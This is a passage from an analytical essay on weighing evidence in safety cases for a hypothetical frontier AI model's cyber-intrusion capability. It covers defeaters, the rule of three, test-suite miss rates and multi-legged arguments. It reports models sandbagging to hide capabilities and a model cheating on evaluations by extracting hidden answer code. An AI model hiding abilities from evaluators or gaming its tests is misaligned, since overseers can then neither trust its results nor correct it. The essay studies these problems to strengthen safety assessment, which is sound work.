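The top claim is unsupported in the first three rows, although the developer's situation is very different in each. The developer needs to investigate a log that nobody has examined, but needs to change M or its safety case if the log is genuine. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and tell users to look at the value of the defeater itself. An unsupported defeater needs further investigation, while a true one means that the main argument needs to be revised.

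The third row depends on more than the likelihood ratio. The developer also needs a side-claim that the log is authentic and that M did the work without human help before the log can make the inability claim false. Until an investigation establishes this, the inability claim is only unsupported. Even if the inability claim is then found false, that does not make the top-level claim false.

The wording of the doubt also matters. Suppose the developer had recorded it as an exact defeater, "M can complete an intrusion of this class without human help". A genuine log would show that this is true and the inability claim is false, but proving the log was forged would not refute the defeater, because M might have the ability anyway. The developer would have to move the 300 failures under the defeater as evidence against it. Proof of the forgery would be enough to refute a narrower doubt, such as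 "this log shows M completing an intrusion".

The assumption that the log is the only open doubt is optimistic. In the earlier count of doubts about M, nobody had yet ruled out weak elicitation or sandbagging. If those doubts are still open, the top claim was already unsupported before the customer wrote in, and the log does not change that, whether it is genuine or forged and however alarming it is.

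Assurance 2.0 has a second assessment that uses probabilities, but strictly it applies only to closed cases. The software can produce approximate figures for open cases, which the report recommends only for tracking progress and deciding where to put effort. Even a small case can require high confidence in each component. When Barrett and colleagues applied the original calculations to a fragment of a cyber case with only seven components, 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each one. One of the two methods they used adds up the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use because they had developed more precise ones that account for how the subclaims support their parent. M's developer can't use any of this to work out how much an unexamined log should count.

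### Leaving the effect to expert judgement

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used way of drawing safety cases, works differently. Its "dialectic extension" lets a reviewer draw a challenge to any claim, or to the link between two claims. If the challenge succeeds, a large X marks the item it refutes. GSN has no third value for claims that are merely in doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues quote the GSN standard as saying that the wider effect of a successful challenge is "a matter for expert judgement", and that people will probably restructure the argument anyway.

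Under GSN, M's reviewers could decide that the safeguards are strong enough to keep the top claim while someone checks the log. Assurance 2.0 would not allow this unless the developer first rewrote the case. But two teams using GSN could draw the same diagram and disagree about whether M is ready for release, and the diagram would not show why. A developer with a deadline could also easily decide that a challenge has no wider effect. The rules of Assurance 2.0 are crude, but they stop a developer from leaving a doubt in the case and ignoring it.

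*Certus* (2025) describes an option between the two, a language for assessing confidence in which a defeater lowers confidence in its parent claim by some degree. Users write their own rules for passing confidence up the tree, and the software checks that those rules treat defeaters sensibly. The log could then count for more than a typing error, which is impossible with the three values. But someone still has to choose the rules, and Graydon and Holloway's review of twelve earlier methods is a reason to be careful with calculated confidence.

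Assurance 2.0 was not fully automated when its rules were published. According to the May 2024 report, its software, Clarissa/ASCE, did not yet support refutational reasoning, the part that deals with false claims. The software may support it now. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a plugin that evaluates arguments with defeaters using all three values. However, the 2024 report described the plugin in similar terms while saying that refutational reasoning was missing, so the description does not prove that it has been added. Their project page, *Assurance 2.0*, lists tools for defeaters and logical assessment but does not mention refutation. An undated release note, Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3*, describes simpler functions, such as adding defeaters to a diagram, marking them as addressed and hiding them.

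### Whether any vague doubt can stop a case

An obvious objection to these rules is that they give anyone a veto. A reviewer can leave the top claim unsupported by attaching the comment "I think there is something wrong here" to a claim. The reviewer does not have to give a reason, and the effect is the same whether or not the doubt is justified.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that active defeaters should exist only while people are developing or exploring a case, and that the finished case should have none. On this view, "unsupported" means that the developer has more work to do, not that the system is unsafe. A vague doubt is a reasonable place to start, because the next step is either to dismiss it or to make it specific enough to investigate.

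Rushby also addresses reviewers who raise nuisance doubts. He argues that a nearly complete case will already have considered most credible objections, so the developer can quickly show that a new one is a repeat or fails for reasons already on record. He expects managers to screen proposed doubts for relevance. This approach could make nuisance doubts easier to dismiss, as long as the developer has done the earlier work properly.

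*Defeater Cards* (2026) suggests a more formal remedy, in which each doubt would come with a rationale and details of its severity, impact and likelihood. Reviewers could then check the reasoning, above all when a developer dismisses a doubt. A reviewer with a vague objection would have to say what was wrong and how badly. Barrett and colleagues similarly propose deciding which doubts to tackle first by considering how likely each is to prove correct, how much it would damage the argument and how much effort it would take to resolve. These details would help people manage their doubts, but would not change the rule that one open doubt is enough.

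The reply about transience is convincing for systems that engineers understand well. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. They write mainly about conventional systems such as aircraft controls. If someone suspects that the testers used the wrong version of the software, an engineer can check the records to settle the question.

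Frontier AI is a much harder case. Rushby concedes that his approach depends on listing every possible contingency, and that machine-learned software makes this difficult because its internal workings are opaque. M's developer may be able to resolve the doubt about the log in a week by examining the customer's system, but it has no comparable way to settle whether M was sandbagging. That doubt could easily remain active for as long as M is in use.

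Assurance 2.0 also shares a weakness with the count of eliminated doubts, because a developer looks better under either if it writes down fewer doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives a mild example. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind's case for being unusually explicit about some of its own possible defeaters, but also listed "unresolved defeaters" among the ways it fell short of the method's requirements. Both judgements are fair, but a company that wanted a clean result could conclude that it should write down fewer doubts, unless outside reviewers are free to add the ones it left out.

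If frontier AI developers applied Assurance 2.0 strictly, they would probably have to accept some important doubts as residual risks or release nothing. The three values would still help show which claims are in question and make someone take responsibility for each doubt. But whether M was released to customers would then depend mostly on how good the reasons were for accepting the doubts nobody could resolve, and the propagation rules take those reasons as given.

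## Why one demonstrated capability can outweigh many negative tests

Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved doubt about the customer's log leaves Model M's top claim unsupported, however weak the log is as evidence. This rule does not help the developer estimate how likely M is to have the capability. To do that, the developer has to weigh the log against the 300 failed attempts, which are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

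The inability claim covers every way of using M, with any prompt and any tools, against any network in the class, so one genuine success refutes it. Failed attempts can never prove the claim, because somebody may later try a prompt that the testers did not. They only support an upper bound on how often M is likely to succeed under similar conditions.

This difference comes partly from how the developer worded the claim. A claim that M succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts could still be true after a single success, since even a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will succeed eventually. But that claim is less reassuring, because an attacker can make thousands of attempts.

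### What 300 failures rule out

If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n, provided n is more than about 30. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed never to have lost a patient in a series of operations.

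The rule follows from a short calculation. If M succeeds with probability p in each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 failures, the limit is about 1% per attempt.

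A limit of 1% is not very low for software that people can run thousands of times. If M succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it has a 74% chance of failing all 300 attempts, but an attacker who ran it 10,000 times could expect about ten successes.

The rule also assumes the attempts are independent. If the testers made ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, the results within a task probably resemble one another, so the true limit is higher than 1%. The limit applies only to the tasks, prompts and tools the testers used.

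Medical reviewers have the same problem with trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they checked for side effects. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. A trial that took no blood samples could enrol a million people and still miss every side effect that shows up only in the blood.

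### Why more attempts stop helping

Let u be the chance that the suite misses the capability altogether, if M has it. The test environment may lack a tool that M needs, for example, in which case every attempt fails. If the suite has no such fault, each attempt by a capable M succeeds with probability p. A capable model then fails all n attempts with probability

u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^n

A model without the capability always fails, so for it the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio in favour of inability is therefore

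1 / [u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^n]

As the testers add attempts, (1 − p)^n shrinks towards zero, but u stays the same. The likelihood ratio therefore approaches 1/u but never exceeds it.

The table below compares M's suite, where u is 10%, with a suite that could not miss the capability in this way. In both cases, a capable M succeeds in 5% of attempts when the suite works, and the chance that M is capable starts at 20%. The numbers are illustrative.

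| Failed attempts | Likelihood ratio, u = 0 | Chance M is capable, u = 0 | Likelihood ratio, u = 10% | Chance M is capable, u = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 13% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 30 | 4.7 | 5.1% | 3.4 | 6.8% |
| 100 | 169 | 0.15% | 9.5 | 2.6% |
| 300 | 4.8 million | 1 in 19 million | 10 | 2.4% |
| 3,000 | Over 10^66 | Effectively zero | 10 | 2.4% |

Which suite the developer has hardly matters for the first 30 attempts. By 100 attempts, M's suite has provided nearly all the evidence it will provide, and the other 200 failures lower the chance that M is capable only from 2.6% to 2.4%.

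The odds that M is capable were 1 to 4 before the tests and 1 to 40 after the 300 failures. The customer's report, an unconfirmed log, is ten times as likely if M is capable as if it isn't, so it brings the odds back to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

If u were zero, the same report would still multiply the odds by ten, but this would only raise the chance that M is capable from about 1 in 19 million to 1 in 1.9 million, so the developer would be right to assume that the log was false. People who disagree about whether 300 failures outweigh one log may therefore be disagreeing about u.

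The calculation assumes that the report is equally strong evidence when the suite misses the capability. This matters because, after 300 failures, nearly all the remaining probability that M is capable comes from that case. If M can complete an intrusion only with a very unusual tool, the suite would miss the capability, but most customers would never see it either, so the report should count for less.

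### The same limit in other fields

Estimates of catastrophic risk have the same weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report which concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. This is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

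P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

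*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes this limit by noting that someone who is only 99% sure an argument is sound should let it reduce a probability by a factor of at most a hundred, whatever number the argument produces. According to the essay, a flawed argument gives no reason to move away from the starting estimate, even though it could just as well have overstated the danger. If M's suite could not have detected the capability, the developer should return to 20%, not to a figure below 2.4%.

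A second argument helps if it could not fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, another team builds its own suite for M, which also has a 10% chance of missing the capability. If the two suites miss for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 1% of the time, and the chance that M is capable falls to about 0.25%. If half the faults that cause the first suite to miss the capability also cause the second to miss it, both miss it 5% of the time, and the chance falls only to about 1.2%. Even then, the second suite lowers the chance far more than another 3,000 attempts with the first would.

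### How much a test setup can miss

A developer cannot determine u from its own results, because the model fails the tests both when it lacks a capability and when the suite misses one it has. The best available evidence comes from tests of the same model by two different methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, says that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration. It cites a 2024 finding by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that on certain tasks changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

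A particularly clear example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* was published in September 2026, on the day OpenAI began to release the model. It reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that presents a task to a model and passes back its answers) and 99.9% with another.

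The standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface and lets them keep notes. The other harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories, as OpenAI designed the model to do. The two headline scores used different reasoning-effort settings, but that does not explain the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

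A score of 62.7% clearly shows some ability, so an earlier result is closer to M's situation. In one of the games, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness preserved its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Across the public games, the two changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

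OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, because it wants to compare companies on equal terms. But a safety case has to cover what customers could do with M, and customers will use whatever harness works best.

Testers also limit how much computing a model can use on each task. AISI reports that until recently this limit made little difference on cyber tasks, because many models stopped making progress early. Since November 2025, AISI and the security company Irregular have found that newer models can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger. In a later study of several kinds of task, AISI concluded that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate capability, especially in newer models. The Decoder reports that the study covered seven benchmarks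 and that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent.

Larger token budgets do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of token limits, which cap the amount of text a model can process, and found that a substantial increase barely improved one model's performance on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. That model may have used the extra tokens unproductively. So u depends on the model as well as the suite, and a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for M.

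None of these studies gives a value for u. They measured changes in scores, mostly on tasks where models already had some success, but a developer needs to know the chance that its own suite would completely miss a particular capability. Still, the results make a value near zero hard to defend. An illustrative 10% seems reasonable for a suite whose testers tried only one harness and one budget.

### Models that hide what they can do

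A suite can also miss a capability because the model is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect this. The team came from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

A red team prepared five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3, and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers could use the password to confirm that these two still had the ability. The other three were not trained to underperform, but the red team could make any of the five models look suspicious by giving it odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

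A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In a further 80 hours, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

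Removing sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the test task, its full performance returned. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also treats training on a few correct demonstrations as a strong standard method. Training on a single demonstration sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement was not a reliable sign of sandbagging.

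That should matter less to M's developer than it did to the blue team. The developer needs to know what M can do, and if M starts to succeed after one demonstration, the inability claim is doubtful whether or not M was hiding the ability. One demonstration probably cannot teach a complicated skill from nothing, but an extensive training course might, and the developer would then have to decide whether an attacker could train M in the same way.

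Training on demonstrations therefore looks like one of the best ways to reduce u, but it has limits. Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations of other tasks did not work, so testers need a correct example of the task they are testing. They also warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals. Their experiment used only one base model, one blue team, and tests with clear right answers. The red team was trying to beat the blue team, so the blue team's poor score is not an estimate of u for ordinary testing.

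A related worry is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. METR (2026) saw substantial reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. This reasoning does not show that Sol held back, and the misbehaviour METR described was mostly cheating to get higher scores. But a model that can recognise a test has one of the abilities it would need to sandbag.

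### A null result with a wide interval

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks, 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

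The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with chatbots did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

A developer could accurately describe this as "no significant difference", but not as proof that chatbots give no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. So few people succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

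By the 1/u limit, the null result is only weak evidence against an effect. The trial had about a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds, so a non-significant result can favour "no effect" over "doubled odds" by a factor of at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6. It had a 73% chance of detecting tripled odds, so the limit for that effect is 1/0.27, or about 3.7.

Other results from the trial suggest that chatbots helped a little. Chatbot users did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial, they estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range counts against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, for people and chatbots like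 those in the study.

The trial provides much less evidence about later models, because it used models from mid-2025. In addition, 40% of the participants who had chatbots never uploaded an image for analysis, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A safety case that cited the trial for a late-2026 model would immediately face an undermining defeater, because the evidence concerns different models.

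The trial is also a reason to be careful with positive results. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, yet the chatbots did not significantly increase the number of beginners who completed the core tasks. Success on a benchmark demonstrates some capability, but perhaps not the dangerous one that the safety case is about.

### When the demonstration is false

A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do a task only if the success is genuine. In M's case, a person may have done the hard steps. M may have found the answer instead of working it out, or a faulty script may have recorded a failed intrusion as a success. The log may come from another model, or from a version of M that the developer does not intend to release.

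METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much false successes can matter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model can complete tasks of that length half the time. But Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
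|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with many tasks that it only found a way round, while counting it as failure may leave out tasks that Sol could have solved without cheating. The right choice also depends on the claim. Stealing the answer does not show that a model can write software, but breaking into the test environment might itself be a relevant demonstration for a claim like M's.

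A true result can also mislead if people compare it with the wrong thing. After Astra's launch, news reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the two scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. The software around the models may account for much of the apparent leap.

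The weight of a report depends on how often false ones occur. Let s be the chance that a capable M leads to a genuine report in its first few weeks of use. Let f be the chance of a false report in the same period, whether or not M is capable. If M is not capable, the developer receives a report with probability f. If M is capable, the probability is s + (1 − s)f. The likelihood ratio is therefore

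[s + (1 − s)f] / f = 1 − s + s/f

Since s is at most 1, the ratio is at most 1/f. False reports limit the weight of a demonstration, just as a faulty suite limits the weight of failed tests.

With s at 18% and f at 2%, the ratio is 9.8, close to the 10 in M's example. The next table varies f while keeping s at 18% and the starting probability that M is capable at 2.4%, its value after the tests. All the table's numbers are illustrative.

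| Chance of a false report | Likelihood ratio | Chance that M is capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 91 | 69% |
| 2% | 9.8 | 20% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 6% |
| 63% | 1.1 | 2.7% |

The last row describes a plausible case. If M has 10,000 customers and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending a false report, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A popular product could therefore attract alarming but mistaken reports regardless of what it can do, and the first one would be very weak evidence until someone checked it.

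The report justifies raising the estimate that M is capable from 2.4% to 20%. That still leaves an 80% chance that M is not capable, so the report is more likely to be false than genuine. A 2% chance of a false report does not make a given report 98% likely to be genuine, because M's tests had already made capability unlikely.

So a single report can be much weaker evidence than 300 failures, and anyone who treats every log as a refutation will often be wrong. But the developer can check a log fairly easily, by looking up which version of M the customer used and whether someone was typing commands during the intrusion. A log that passes these checks is much less likely to be a false report, and it moves M towards the top row of the table. Reducing u is usually harder, because it means finding out what the testers failed to think of.

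The most useful check is probably to run M again with the customer's prompts and tools. If it completes the intrusion under supervision, the inability claim is false and the 300 failures no longer matter. A failure would be less conclusive. If M succeeds in 5% of attempts with the customer's setup, it would still fail 20 reruns in a row 36% of the time, and the developer would need about 60 failures to bring the upper limit on M's success rate down to 5%. Even 60 would prove little if the developer could not reproduce the customer's network, because whatever let M succeed there might be missing from every rerun.

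## Combining separate lines of argument when they disagree

The customer's log raises the chance that Model M is capable of an intrusion from 2.4% to 20%, but the developer's case for releasing M also relies on safeguards that are meant to stop the harm even if M is capable. The log may not count against those safeguards. Whether the top claim still holds depends on how the inability argument and the safeguards argument combine.

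### Why engineers build several legs

The idea of supporting one claim with separate arguments comes from engineering. A nuclear reactor, for example, can have two protection systems of different design, either of which can shut it down if the other fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, ask whether one argument can likewise support a claim if the other is flawed.

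Engineers have already built safety cases from separate lines of argument, called legs. The case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had two legs. One concerned the quality of the design process, and the other relied on examining and testing the finished product. Another common pair is a long run of tests and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Sometimes two legs use the same evidence, assessed by different analysts.

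More evidence of the same kind can't correct a false assumption. Suppose that a run of tests would justify 99% confidence in a claim, provided the tests resemble real use. If engineers are only 99% sure that they do, and the claim may well be false if they don't, the doubt about the claim roughly doubles, to 2%. More tests of the same kind could remove only half of that doubt, but a separate line of argument with different assumptions might reduce the rest.

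### What independence would require

Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs of an argument independent if the doubt left by both together equals the doubt left by one multiplied by the doubt left by the other. If two independent legs each justify 90% confidence, together they would justify 99%, because the remaining doubt is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

They think this is unlikely in practice. An engineer who learns that the tests did not resemble real use may start to wonder how well the team understood the system, and so trust its specification less too. They also cite a 1986 study by Henrion and Fischhoff of how physicists measured constants such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world checked each other's work for more than a century and still overestimated the accuracy of their results.

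One of their examples has two testing legs. Each justifies 90% confidence if its assumptions are true, and each has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. A single leg then justifies 81% confidence. For the pair, let r be the chance that both legs rest on false assumptions. If the claim is always false in that case, and two sound legs are no better than one, the doubt is at most

0.1 × (1 − r) + r

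| Chance that both legs rest on false assumptions | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if unrelated) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

If the two lines of argument always fail together, the second adds no support for the claim. The 90% ceiling comes from the cautious assumption that the claim could be false even when both lines are sound. If the claim were certain whenever both were sound, independent lines would justify 97.2% confidence.

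A proof and a set of tests can do better, because a valid proof leaves no statistical doubt. With the same 10% chance of a false assumption in each leg, the tests alone justify 81% confidence and the proof alone 90%. Together they justify 98.1% if the assumptions are unrelated, but 94.5% if the tests also rest on a false assumption in half the cases where the proof does.

Engineers can try to design argument legs whose weak points don't overlap. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that this may be easier for arguments than for machines, if people understand the weaknesses of arguments better. But each leg would probably have to assume less, and would then need more evidence to justify the same confidence.

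### Littlewood and Wright's model

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies the proof-and-testing pair in more detail. It examines the claim that a safety system fails in fewer than one in a thousand cases where it has to act. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with probabilities for how each depends on the others.

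In the testing leg, engineers run the system 4,602 times and see no failures. They rely on an oracle, a method for deciding whether each result is correct. In the verification leg, they show that the system meets its specification.

Either leg of the argument, testing or verification, can be misleading. Under the model's assumptions, a system passes every test if the oracle is wrong, however bad the system is, and always passes verification if the specification is wrong. A wrong specification also makes the system more likely to be bad, and the misunderstanding that produced it may have affected the oracle too.

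The model has a dozen parameters. In the example where a second leg helps most, they have these values:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Specification and oracle both correct | 25% |
| Only the specification correct | 40% |
| Only the oracle correct | 25% |
| Neither correct | 10% |
| Chance that the system is perfect, if the specification is correct | 50% |
| Chance that the system is perfect, if the specification is wrong | 40% |
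| Average failure rate of an imperfect system | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that a perfect system fails verification against a correct specification | 1% |
| Chance that an imperfect system passes verification against a correct specification | 4% |

The doubt about the claim is 12% after either successful verification or successful testing alone, and 4.5% after both, just over a third as much.

Multiplying 12% by 12% gives 1.4%, which is too optimistic, partly because it counts the engineers' starting confidence twice. With these parameters, the doubt is only about 20% before anyone has seen any evidence, and each 12% already takes that low starting figure into account.

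Even the 4.5% depends on a convenient relationship between the two kinds of error. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and of the oracle as positively related, with a covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities they print give −0.075. The specification is wrong 35% of the time and the oracle 50% of the time, so unrelated errors would coincide 17.5% of the time. In the printed example they coincide only 10% of the time. Putting other values into the same formula, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives these results:

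| Relationship between the errors | Chance that both are wrong | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tend not to coincide (as printed) | 10% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Unrelated | 17.5% | 13% | 6.9% |
| They tend to coincide | 25% | 13% | 9.1% |

Verification alone leaves 12% doubt in every row. Littlewood and Wright expect errors in the specification and the oracle to coincide more often than they would by chance. In that case, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt, rather than almost two-thirds.

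### How good news can lower confidence

Adding a second leg can also lower confidence, even when that leg succeeds and would have raised confidence on its own. Littlewood and Wright searched by computer for parameter values that produce this result and found the following case.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
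| Both | 96.7% |

The expert in this example starts out thinking there is only a 0.03% chance that the specification is wrong. But if it is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, and the system is probably very bad.

The expert considers the tests first and, after 10,006 runs without a failure, is nearly certain that the system is good enough. The chance that the specification is wrong rises slightly, to 0.04%, because a faulty oracle would also explain the absence of failures, and when the oracle is faulty, the specification often is too.

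The system then passes verification. The expert thought it very unlikely that the system was perfect, and almost no imperfect system passes verification against a correct specification. A pass therefore had only about a 1% chance if the specification was correct, but was certain if it was wrong. Because a pass is nearly a hundred times more likely with a wrong specification, the probability that the specification is wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%.

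If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, and the system would have passed all 10,006 tests however bad it was. The expert can no longer use the tests as evidence against this possibility, and the doubt about the claim rises from 0.04% to 3.3%.

Without the tests, the same verification cuts the doubt about the claim from 20% to 3.4%, even though it raises the doubt about the specification to 3.9%. After the tests, there is hardly any doubt about the claim left to remove, so the expert notices only the added doubt about the specification.

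Littlewood and Wright admit that some of these values, such as the near-certainty about the specification, probably don't match what real experts believe. They also could not find any values for which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowers confidence, and they suspect that none exist. So the example shows that a second leg may not help, but not that this often matters.

The suspicion about the oracle seems more relevant to AI. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower the expert's confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the expert starts to suspect that the oracle is missing failures. If M failed all 300 attempts, including some its testers had expected to be easy, they should have a similar worry, because a broken scoring script would produce the same record.

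### When one leg fails

Littlewood and Wright analyse only the case in which both legs succeed. They point out that some industries would accept no other result. In the UK nuclear industry, for instance, a failure during testing would be unacceptable whatever the statistics implied.

A test failure would also refute the verification leg, whose conclusion is that the system is perfect. Bloomfield and Littlewood say the case then has only the testing leg, which may still be strong enough. For example, with one failure and 6,635 successful runs, engineers could claim with 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands.

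If the log proved genuine, M's developer would likewise have to decide whether the safeguards leg is enough.

Assurance 2.0 treats alternative arguments as a conjunction, so every argument, or "leg", has to hold, and a developer can't decide that one is enough without rewriting the case. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that if one leg were enough, a developer could complete it and neglect the others, which would defeat the purpose of having them. They make an exception for templates that cover several versions of a product. For example, a lighting company could show that a bulb lasts long enough by arguing that it is an LED or that its label guarantees 10,000 hours, and any particular bulb needs only one of these arguments.

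Bloomfield and Littlewood reject a claim if either of the two lines of argument, or legs, leads to rejection. This makes people less likely to accept a false claim, just as a second protection system makes a reactor less likely to keep running when it should stop. It also makes them more likely to reject a true claim, and Littlewood and Wright do not include the consequences of that in their analysis.

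On a probabilistic reading, one sound leg of the argument can support the claim on its own when another leg is in doubt. M can cause the harm only if it is capable of doing so and the safeguards fail, so strong safeguards keep the risk low even if M turns out to be capable.

The conjunctive reading is clearly right when the legs cover different parts of a claim. In Barrett and colleagues' cyber case, one supporting claim covers conventional attacks and another covers novel ones, and good evidence about conventional attacks can't make up for a doubt about novel ones. The conjunctive reading is also sensible when the developer needs both legs to reach the required confidence, or when the doubt about one leg suggests that the developer has misunderstood something that affects the other.

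The probabilistic reading is right when the remaining leg supports the whole claim, is strong enough by itself, and is not open to the same doubt. The developer should be able to show all of this in writing. A developer who can do so could also satisfy Assurance 2.0 by removing the inability leg and making the case depend explicitly on the safeguards.

### The two legs of Model M

The illustrative risk for M is the chance that both conditions for the harm are met:

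risk = chance that M is capable × chance that the safeguards fail, if M is capable

| Situation | M is capable | Safeguards fail, if M is capable | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the tests, before the report | 2.4% | 5% | 0.12% |
| After the report | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| After a report that also shows no reaction from the safeguards | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| M proves capable, with no new doubt about the safeguards | 100% | 5% | 5% |

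The original report makes the risk about eight times as high, but the safeguards still keep it at 1%. Even if M proved capable, the risk would be 5%, so the developer could rely on the safeguards alone if it had already judged that risk acceptable.

The risk in the third row is much higher because one report weakens both legs. If the log also shows that the safeguards did not react to the intrusion, the developer has to reconsider the 5% chance that the safeguards fail as well as the 2.4% for the inability leg. If the chance that the safeguards fail rises to 50%, the risk becomes 10%, about 80 times what it was before the report. A developer who treated the log only as a doubt about the inability leg would still put the risk at 1%.

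The 10% may be somewhat too high. The calculation assumes this log is as believable as the original, but a forged log would show no reaction from the safeguards either. An investigator would therefore look for the developer's own records of the session before drawing conclusions about the safeguards.

A common-cause doubt, which affects several legs at once, can exist long before anyone sends in a log. M never completed an intrusion during testing, so nobody has seen how the safeguards respond to one. The developer must have estimated the 5% in some other way, perhaps by having people stage attacks. If M is more capable than the developer thought, those attacks may have been easier to stop than M's would be. Both legs could also depend on the same mistaken belief about which tools customers connect to M.

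### Adding doubts together

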